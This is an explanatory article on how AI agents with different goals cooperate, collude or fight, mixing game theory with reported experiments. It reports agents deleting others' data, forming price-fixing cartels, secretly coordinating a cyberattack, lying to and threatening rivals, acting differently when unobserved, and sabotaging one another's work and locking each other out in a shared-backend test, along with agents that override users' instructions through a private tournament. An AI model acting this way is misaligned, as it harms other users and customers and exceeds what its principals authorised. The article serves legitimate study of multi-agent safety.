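# Cooperation and conflict among AI agents with different abilities and goals

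## What cooperation, conflict and disposition mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of an objective. Most agents today are language models with tools from a developer, such as a command line or a web browser, and written instructions from a user. As people give them more work, agents with different developers and users meet in the same codebases, markets and booking systems. To study whether they cooperate there, researchers use experiments and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

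In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two agents, A and B, that belong to different people and run on one shared machine. A has just finished downloading a large dataset. B's owner asks it to install a software package, but the disk is full, so B empties the downloads folder to make room. B completes its task, and A has to start the download again. To measure how often agents behave as B did, the researchers gave 17 language models tasks that needed something already in use, such as a graphics processor, a file lock or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task but the task already under way failed. Every test case had a clash built into it, so this figure does not estimate how often the problem happens in ordinary work. The tests also only covered harm to running programs and calendar bookings, which could not object or retaliate.

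In *SCARCE* (2026), several coding agents, each with its own task and hard deadline, depend on one shared machine to compile and test their code. They bid for time on it with credits they received at the start. The shortage is much like the one on B's disk, but an agent in this experiment can issue commands only during the slot it has won, whereas B had the privileges to delete whatever was in its way.

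Everyday words make it hard to discuss clearly whether a population of agents with different goals and abilities must end up peaceful or must end up hostile. The word "cooperative", for example, can describe what an agent tends to do, what it did on one occasion, or how things turned out for everybody.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is by one agent's own objective. The objective need not be selfish. For example, an agent that schedules deliveries for a food bank gets a high payoff when the food arrives. An agent usually acts on behalf of a person or group, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls its principal. If the agent works as intended, its payoffs follow what the principal wants, so agents can come into conflict because their principals disagree.

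Two agents can have identical payoffs, as when one company runs both and scores only the joint result, or exactly opposed payoffs, as in chess. Most situations of practical interest fall in between, and game theorists call them mixed-motive games because the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. A and B both lose if the machine crashes, but each would like more of the disk. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write a mixed-motive payoff as α times a private part plus (1 − α) times a part that the whole group shares. When α is 0 the agents are a team, and when α is 1 each pursues only its private part, which may or may not interfere with the others.

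Capability is what an agent can do, and disposition is its tendency to act cooperatively or aggressively across a range of situations. The experiment of Xie and colleagues separates the two fairly well. In 64.7% of runs, agents explicitly recognized that another task held the resource, and in 68.5% of those runs they deliberately interfered with it anyway. When the researchers added one sentence asking the agent to avoid affecting existing work, deliberate interference fell by about 7 percentage points, while recognition of the conflict barely changed. The added sentence therefore affected the agents' disposition more than their capability to recognize the conflict.

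An agent's disposition belongs to the whole agent, meaning the model, its instructions and its harness (the software that runs the model and passes it tools), so "model X is cooperative" is at best shorthand. When Xie and colleagues ran the same model on the same case in two different harnesses, its decision about whether to interfere differed 17.9% of the time. Some of that difference is probably chance, since most cases were run only once per setting.

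A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable in this limited sense, but it need not be good for anyone, and all the agents might prefer a different outcome.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

AI agents with good dispositions can still fail to cooperate if they have learned incompatible conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Both models aimed to clear the road, and each was competent by the convention it had learned, but together they failed to clear it in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

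Hammond and colleagues use the term "miscoordination" for cases where agents with the same goal fail to act together. It is one of three types of failure they distinguish by whether the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wanted them to cooperate. They expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other, but it still occurs. In *CooperBench* (2026), coding agents that worked together did much worse than one agent that did the same total workload alone.

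In the same scheme, conflict is a failure among agents with different goals, who end up worse off than they would have been under an available agreement. The standard example is a shared fishery. Each boat gains from a larger catch, but if the boats together take more than the stock can replace, they all lose the fishery. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of language-model agents fished a common lake, grazed a common pasture or managed shared pollution. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models tested, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, but the problem has the same structure whichever model is used.

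Hammond and colleagues formally define a conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. By this definition, a theft may not count as a conflict. If B could install its package only by deleting A's data, the deletion hurt A, but no alternative would have helped A without hurting B. If B could have deleted old temporary files instead, deleting A's data was wasteful and counts as a conflict. Harm to one agent is therefore different from waste, and a measure of one can miss the other.

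Collusion is cooperation that harms others or that was not supposed to happen. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that set prices automatically in response to market data. Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition, most plausibly because the algorithms had learned to keep prices up. Language models can also collude on prices. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same good, with the same wholesale cost, and were each instructed to maximize their own profit. With a private channel, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny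 using a public listings board.

These sellers did not need a kindly disposition to cooperate, because each pursued its own profit and avoiding a price war was profitable. An observer who saw only the sellers' side would record a success, but their customers paid higher prices. "More cooperation" is therefore not a safe goal for AI agents unless it specifies who should cooperate and at whose expense.

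Reducing all three failures at once is also hard. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that training against one failure can make another worse. OpenAI agents under evaluation had used a hidden message board to coordinate a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subordinates in a team played an important part, because it taught them to defer to other agents. Training in the opposite direction caused other problems. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand adversarial agents and to run a business, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in a simulated vending contest. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out. Two cases do not establish a general rule, but the mechanism Anderson describes is plausible,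 because the deference that helps agents work as a team also helps them conspire.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model of conflict among capable, clear-sighted agents is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each of two agents chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. On the shared machine, cooperating might mean using no more than half of the disk, and defecting might mean taking as much as possible. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

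| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. More intelligence does not help, since neither agent has made a mistake.

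The exact numbers matter for some purposes. Here, two agents that took turns exploiting each other would each average 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation, so mutual cooperation is the best they can do on equal terms.

A cooperative disposition can change the result if it is strong enough. Suppose that A adds a fraction w of B's payoff to its own. If B cooperates, A values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5, so cooperating is better once w exceeds two-thirds. If B defects, A values cooperating at 5w and defecting at 1 + w, so cooperating is better once w exceeds a quarter. A therefore cooperates whatever B does if w is above two-thirds, and defects whatever B does if w is below a quarter. In between, A's best choice is the opposite of B's, as in the game called hawk-dove. So a mild concern for others, of the sort a developer might hope to instil, may not be enough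 to make two agents cooperate in a single meeting.

### Playing again

Agents often meet more than once, so they can reward or punish each other later for choices made now. But repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both agents know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they will defect in round 100 because no later round can bring reward or punishment. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they will defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this backward induction and notes that people in long games mostly ignore it until the last few rounds.

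The analysis changes when the agents don't know which round will be the last. Let d be the probability, after each round, that another round follows. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that is certain to play on but values each round's payoff at d times that of the round before. Suppose both agents follow what game theorists call the grim strategy, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever.

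An agent that keeps cooperating with such a partner expects

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

An agent that defects now gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, because the partner never cooperates again:

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperation is worth keeping when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, and so d ≥ 0.5. Betrayal gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later round, so it brings no net gain if the agent expects at least one more round. The agent expects exactly one more round when d = 0.5.

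Two entirely selfish agents with d above 0.5 can cooperate indefinitely, because each does better that way. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used these same four payoffs with language models. The models could exchange messages and did not know that the game would stop after 15 rounds. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. This fits the theory, but the high rate alone does not rule out a simple habit of being agreeable.

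Agents need not share the same d. What counts is an effective value that combines the chance of meeting again with the weight the agent gives to later payoffs. An agent with an 80% chance of another round that values the next payoff at half of today's has an effective d of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Pair it with an agent whose effective d is 0.9:

| | Agent with d = 0.4 | Agent with d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
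| Both cooperate throughout | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| This agent defects first, then both defect | 5.7 | 14.0 |
| Both defect from the start | 1.7 | 10.0 |

The patient agent gets 30 from steady cooperation and only 14 if it defects, but the impatient agent gets slightly more from defecting, 5.7 rather than 5. If the patient agent can work this out in advance, it will defect from the first round too, because that gives it 10, while cooperating and being betrayed would leave it with 9. Both then defect throughout, and one agent's patience makes no difference. The impatient agent ends with 1.7, although steady cooperation would have given it 5. A harsher punishment can't solve this, since permanent defection is already the worst that one player can do to the other in this game.

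Language models seem to take future rounds into account, though not all in the same way. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents chose whether to help one another at a cost to themselves. Most models cooperated more when later rounds carried more weight, particularly models trained to reason at length. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would stop after each round. Google's Gemini became less forgiving as that chance rose from 10% to 25%, and at 75% it defected unconditionally. OpenAI's model became more forgiving between 10% and 25%. The two models faced the same odds but behaved as if they had different values of d, or as if one of them was not doing this calculation. A mismatch like the one in the table could therefore arise between agents in the same situation because they come from different developers.

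### Many stable outcomes

Patient agents will not necessarily cooperate. Suppose two agents both have d = 0.9. If both play the grim strategy, they cooperate forever and expect 30 each. If both defect in every round, they expect 10 each, and this is also an equilibrium, because an agent that tried cooperating with a permanent defector would get 0 instead of 1 in that round and change nothing afterwards. The agents have the same payoffs, patience and intelligence in both cases, but they cooperate only in the first.

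The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it for years before anyone published it. It says that when a game repeats and the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more on average than the minimum the others could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 per round. Constant cooperation gives each player more than this, as do patterns in which players cooperate only occasionally and patterns that favour one side. Permanent defection gives each player exactly the minimum and is also stable. Swistak (2025) explains in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that researchers refer to folk theorems in the plural because each version of the repeated game has the same abundance of equilibria.

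A lopsided pattern can work even for the mismatched pair. Suppose both agents cooperate in odd-numbered rounds, while in even-numbered rounds the impatient agent defects and the patient one still cooperates. Any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. The impatient agent now expects about 5.95, more than the 5.7 it would get by cheating. The patient agent expects about 15.8, which is roughly half of what equal cooperation would have brought but more than the 14 it could get by cheating or the 10 it would get from permanent defection. The arrangement holds because neither agent gains by breaking it. However, the patient agent is accepting exploitation in half the rounds to keep the other cooperating in the rest, so whether to call this cooperation is partly a matter of taste.

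The theorem requires that the agents be patient enough, and that each can observe what the other did and recognize it when they meet again. This is not guaranteed for software that an owner can copy, rename or restart. When the conditions hold, even a demanding form of equilibrium places virtually no restriction on what an observer might see over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game (Rasmusen, 1992). A log of a thousand rounds between two agents is therefore compatible with both being perfectly rational, whether the rounds were all hostile or all friendly.

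Rationality narrows the set of stable outcomes but usually leaves several, which counts against both the claim that sufficiently rational agents must all cooperate and the claim that they must all fight. Which outcome occurs then depends on other factors, such as the agents' expectations of one another, a convention, the rules of the setting where they meet, or the dispositions they bring from training. Those dispositions vary between models, as the title of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) indicates.

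## The cooperative tendencies of current models

The dispositions a model acquires in training help predict its behavior as an agent only if they are fairly stable, so that a model that cooperates more than others in one setting tends to do so in other settings too. A first step in testing this is to have many models play the same games, as Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University did in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026).

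### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which players choose how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. Other games included auctions and bargaining problems. Before each choice, the model read the rules in plain words and a full history of play. The options had neutral names such as J and F, so a model could not just pick the one called "cooperate". Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated that number. The models had no system prompt, which normally tells an agent what its job is.

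The models were about equally good at coordinating. In coordination games, players made matching choices in 62% to 85% of rounds, depending on the model. The coefficient of variation across models (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, a score for how well a model reasons about other players' reasoning. Cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier research that Affonso cites found that people cooperate about 37% of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 Nano coordinated about as well as the other models, so a general lack of skill probably does not explain why it almost never cooperated.

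Models that cooperated more often did not demand less in bargaining games, where models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total. They did tend to trust their partners more. On an index from 0 to 1 that measures how much a player entrusts to a partner who may keep it, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. On average, Anthropic's six models cooperated about 60% of the time, Google's six about 35% and OpenAI's eight about 30%. The four larger Claude models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. But models from the same developer also differed a lot, and OpenAI's ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Among these 20 models, the developer accounts for only a little over a third of the variance in cooperation, so knowing the developer helps a user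 predict an agent's behavior only to a limited extent. Affonso did not test the developer effect formally, because there were too few models from each company.

The models also faced different opponents, which affects comparisons between them. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and simple programs with fixed strategies. The nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, played only the fixed programs, and only once in each combination. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the rounds it was responding to, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with an overall cooperation rate of 39.8%. After the first round, Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 37%. If Haiku's opponents had been as cooperative as Opus's and it had responded to them in the same way as before, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time. Nearly half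 of the gap between the two models may therefore come from the difference in opponents. This estimate is rough because some opponents cooperate more with a model that cooperates first.

### How models respond to the other player

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated just after the other player had cooperated and just after the other player had defected. These two rates describe a model better than its overall cooperation rate does.

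| Model | Overall cooperation | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played something close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Affonso calls models like this strict reciprocators, and calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperated after a defection. The two types differ little on this measure. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections and Opus 4.6 after about 8 of 179, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 did so even less often than Gemini 3 Pro, yet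 Affonso counts it as a strict reciprocator.

GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash defected whatever the other player did. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after the other player cooperated and 22.2% of the time after the other player defected, so a partner could get slightly more cooperation from it by defecting. Affonso could not tell whether this pattern came from the model's training.

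A reciprocator's overall cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponents. The larger Claude models cooperated in every round with a program that always cooperated. Against one that always defected, Opus 4.6 would cooperate about 14% of the time over ten rounds if it opened by cooperating and then kept to its usual 4.5% rate. Its overall rate of 71.5% is an average over the opponents Affonso chose, and a different selection could have put it almost anywhere between 14% and 100%.

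The last round is informative because nobody can punish a defection there. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Three Claude models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) still cooperated 56% to 59% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round, so it could not show a similar drop.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, whereas Gemini 3 Pro builds a reputation and then exploits it. The account of Gemini is persuasive, because its drop in cooperation from 54% to zero in the final round is hard to explain without some grasp of the incentive. The account of Claude is weaker, because a model that played tit-for-tat and ignored the round number would also carry on as before in round 10. Opus 4.6 did almost exactly that, cooperating 55.6% of the time in round 9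 and 56.9% in round 10. Affonso accepts that these models may simply not be inclined to reason backward from the end. Either way, a test that stopped a round early would have shown little difference between the two kinds of model.

Only the 16 cheaper models played against one another, in 120 pairings with five trials each. As expected from their response rates, cooperative models cooperated less when they met defectors. Most models cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves, and many cooperated less. A developer that tests its agent only against copies of itself will therefore tend to overestimate how much it cooperates with other models.

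### Changes between generations

A model's tendency to cooperate may change from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Some of this fall may reflect size rather than generation, because the Nano models are smaller than the Minis, but the rate fell from 50.3% to 6.3% among the Minis alone. In Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. All of these models played in the same tournament, so the difference in opponents between cheap and frontier models does not explain the changes.

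Neither trend holds for larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Each frontier model played so few trials that these estimates could be off by about ten points in either direction, and they do not establish whether more capable models cooperate more.

The newest models Affonso tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures do not cover Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, any later model, or any Kimi model. Results for two developers' small models moved by more than 40 points in opposite directions within a few generations, so extending either trend to newer models would be guesswork.

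### Where the tendencies come from

Language models first learn from huge collections of text, which overlap a good deal between developers. Each developer then trains its model further on how to behave. Affonso thinks the shared text explains why models are similar in strategic skill and the later training explains why they differ in how cooperative they are. This is plausible, but comparing finished models cannot confirm it, because they differ in many other ways.

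A series of Claude models gives more direct evidence. The company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business for a year with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at one location and can message each other. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there. The same model cooperated most in Affonso's games, which is consistent with this result. Sellers who could undercut each other face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and an agent that reciprocates will keep its prices up as long as the others do.

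Anthropic trained the next version, Opus 4.7, in business and in resisting hostile agents, and later partly blamed this training for Claude's dishonesty. The company left the training out of Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of Anthropic's documentation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the testers found no case of the deception or power-seeking they had seen in recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, so Anderson was not quite right to write that the cartels had disappeared as well. In one run it agreed with its competitors to raise the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and it often threatened a price war against sellers who strayed from the agreed prices.

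The change also made Opus 4.8 easier to cheat. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. In the Arena it lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic attributes the gullibility and weak bargaining to the missing training. Andon Labs found that the model did much better when it reasoned less and so filled its memory less often, which suggests another possible cause of the poor results. When Opus 4.8 turned down a shady deal, its written reasoning tended to focus on possible penalties, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics. If penalties were the real reason, Opus 4.8 might accept such deals when nobody was checking.

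The improvement did not carry over to later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a return to deceptive negotiation, including a lie to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would still occur about one time in ten. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. This may be partly because Fable 5 sent about six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8, but the share of its messages that tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also joined price-fixing schemes and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT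 model and one for a Kimi model.

The drop in misbehaviour from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is fairly good evidence that training shapes how a model treats other agents, and can do so in ways the developer did not intend. The comparison is not a clean experiment, though, because Anthropic changed other things between versions and each test used only a few runs.

### How far the prompt moves behaviour

All of Affonso's figures come from one way of presenting the games. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the goal and the personality in the prompt, but did not do so at scale. Other researchers have, and they often find large effects.

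*GT-HarmBench* (2026) presented 14 models with realistic scenarios structured as a prisoner's dilemma or as chicken, a game in which the worst result comes when neither side gives way. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the same scenarios, the models chose the Nash equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often and the best outcome for the group 10.6 points less often. When the models saw only the payoffs, most defected in the prisoner's dilemma, and the average defection rate across models was 91%. A model that looks selfish when given only a payoff table may therefore behave better in a realistic setting, at least in this benchmark's scenarios.

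The wording of a prompt affects how much models cooperate, even when the payoffs are equally visible. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varied one feature of the prompt at a time in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Moral language in the instructions raised cooperation. Some ways of writing the description of the player's character also raised it, while others lowered it. The format of the model's memory of past rounds had little effect, usually shifting cooperation by less than 10 percentage points. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate about 31 points more when the prompt describes sharing between friends than when it describes business. That estimate is weak because it covers only three models and relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications.

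These results show that a model's cooperation rate is not fixed, but models could still have dispositions. A friendly prompt might make every model more cooperative without changing their ranking, just as one person can be quieter than another both at work and at home, even if both talk more at home. A prompt that changed some models' cooperation a lot and others' hardly at all would undermine this idea, because the wording could then determine which model is more cooperative.

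*SODE* (2026) tested a reminder to think about the long term, without changing the payoffs or the rules. With a generous partner, the reminder made a model trained to reason at length cooperate much more steadily, but it hardly changed the behavior of a model trained mainly to follow instructions. With a partner that played an extortionate strategy, the reasoning model's cooperation collapsed with or without the reminder. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cites earlier work in which the language a prompt was written in sometimes mattered about as much as the choice of model.

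*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared how several open models and people played with a fixed partner and with changing partners. A Qwen model cooperated every time in both conditions, and Falcon and Gemma came close. The researchers called the options blue and yellow and discouraged explicit game theory, but the models still cooperated more than people did. This behaviour is stable but does not look very strategic, because a player that responds to incentives should care whether it will meet the same partner again.

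Results from separate studies of similar models are also mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier research in which Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. In Affonso's study, LLaMA 3.3 also cooperated rarely (19.9% overall), but it cooperated less after the other player cooperated than after the other player defected. Both studies found little cooperation, but the models responded differently to the other player. This is only a loose check, because the model versions and set-ups differed.

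It seems reasonable to say that models have dispositions, as long as the claim includes the conditions. For example, there is good evidence that Opus 4.6 usually returns cooperation in ten-round games with neutral wording and no system prompt. But a real agent's prompt will contain many instructions that Affonso's did not.

### Measuring properties instead of scores

Some researchers doubt that more games of this sort are worth running. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2026), Cecilia Elena Tilli gives four reasons why cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence of how advanced agents will act in the world. Results from simple games may not generalize, and complicated games make it hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Models react to framing unrelated to the incentives, and they have probably read about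 the classic games in training. They may cooperate because they are poor at pursuing goals, which would make the results falsely reassuring. And they may behave differently when they recognize a test.

The point about poor strategy is somewhat weaker now, because Gemini 3 Pro's defections in round 10 are what a competent player would choose, and the models that fix prices in the Arena are clearly pursuing profit. It still applies to the open models that cooperated with everyone. The point about recognizing tests looks stronger. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation, and it is hard to know what such a model would do with real customers. It must be at least as easy for a model to tell that a payoff table with options called J and F is a test.

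Tilli proposes breaking cooperation down into properties that researchers can measure one at a time, in many tasks. These include how heavily an agent discounts future rewards, whether it keeps commitments at a cost to itself, whether it punishes others for breaking norms, and how easily others can exploit it. Some of the properties are capabilities, and others are dispositions, which Tilli calls propensities. Researchers would then need to find out how each property affects the outcome when agents interact. In GovSim, for example, groups of models managed the shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

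The vending tests show why this could be more useful than a single score. Opus 4.8 was both more honest and easier to exploit than Opus 4.7, and a single score for cooperativeness would hide that the two changed together. Affonso's response rates are already a step in this direction, since they measure readiness to return cooperation separately from readiness to forgive.

Tilli acknowledges that if researchers leave out an important property or define one badly, their predictions could fail, and nobody would notice from the property tests alone. She would therefore keep simulated dilemmas only as a check. Researchers would first predict from the measured properties how a group of agents will behave, then run the simulation to see whether they were right.

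## When different goals lead to conflict

Whether agents cooperate depends on what their principals have asked for as well as on their dispositions. Agents with the same goal can clash while agents with different goals cooperate, as a small example shows.

Suppose agents A and B have to divide 10 units of compute and 10 units of storage. A trains models, so it values each unit of compute at 3 and each unit of storage at 1. B keeps archives, so it values compute at 1 and storage at 3. If they split everything equally, each gets 5 units of both, for a payoff of 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20. If A takes all the compute and B takes all the storage, each gets 10 × 3 = 30. Both gain from this trade only because their goals differ.

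If B instead has the same values as A, a unit of compute is worth 3 to either agent and a unit of storage is worth 1, so their payoffs add up to 40 however they divide the resources. No trade can help both of them, because whatever one gains the other loses. Their interests in the split are completely opposed even though they value the resources identically.

Some cases fall in between. If B values each unit of either resource at 2, A can keep 8 units of compute and let B have the other 2 and all the storage, which gives each of them a total value of 24.

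| B's values for compute and storage | Equal split | Best deal that gives both the same payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 20 each | 30 each |
| 2 and 2 | 20 each | 24 each |
| 3 and 1 | 20 each | 20 each |

The two agents with identical values are rivals because each wants the resources for itself. If both wanted one shared archive to be complete, neither would care which of them held the disk. This difference can be hard to see in instructions. Two agents told to "finish my user's job first" have the same instruction, but they conflict when they serve different users because only one job can be first.

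Even rivals can usually both gain from an agreement. Suppose the two agents with identical values fight and destroy 4 units of compute. The total falls from 40 to 28, so if they come out even, each has 14, less than the 20 each could have accepted at the start. Agents sometimes fail to strike such a bargain, and the reasons depend a good deal on their relative power.

Agents also cannot always settle a conflict by dividing things between them. If one agent has to rewrite a program in Rust and another has to rewrite the same program in Go, writing half of it in each language would not satisfy both.

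### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic tested a case like this in August 2026, after seeing similar behavior in real use. The company ran three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had instructions to move the same Python backend (the part of a web service that runs behind the scenes) to a new language, but each had a different target language. The backend was on a fourth machine that all three could reach. At the start, the agents had no information about each other. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

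Agents based on every model in the test quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing their work on purpose. They began to sabotage each other and protect their own changes by stopping each other's programs, cutting off each other's access and disguising their own code. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the episodes went on. The suspicion that started it was mistaken, since each agent was only following its instructions, but once the sabotage had begun, the agents were right to think that others were working against them.

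Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up and refused to take part any longer.
- **Truce:** all three agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the agents were still in conflict when the time ran out.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

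The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, an agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. These episodes count as truces because the classification depends on how the conflict ended. Someone who relied on the service, or whose agent spent an hour locked out, might care more about what happened before the truce.

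In many truces, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions and were not dealing with an attacker. They left apologies in text files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to decide. This seems to be the right response, because the agents could not learn from each other which language the organization wanted.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a tournament. They agreed to compare how well the application performed in each language, and the losers would hand over the codebase. The agent working in Rust proposed one such contest because it expected to win. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and it took care not to look as if it was picking measurements that favored it. The other two agents lost and accepted the result gracefully.

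A tournament is a sensible way to settle a dispute over something indivisible. Suppose an agent gets 1 if its language wins and 0 otherwise. If half of all fights end with no winner, three evenly matched agents can each expect one-sixth from fighting. A fair tournament would give each an expected one-third, so all three should prefer it beforehand. Afterwards, the losers have no selfish reason to keep their promise, but the Mythos 5 agents kept theirs anyway.

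But the losing agents kept the peace by honoring their deal with each other instead of their users' instructions, and no user had approved that deal. The choice of language belonged to the users, and one who asked for Go might have had a good reason that a speed test would miss, for example that nobody else on the staff could read Rust. A truce that ends with a request for human help avoids this problem, so counting every truce as a success is too generous.

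#### What caused the fighting

The three agents in each episode were copies of one model with the same tools but different assigned target languages, so a difference between models cannot explain why they fought. The model still affected how the conflict ended, since Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 faced the same task and mostly finished it in different ways.

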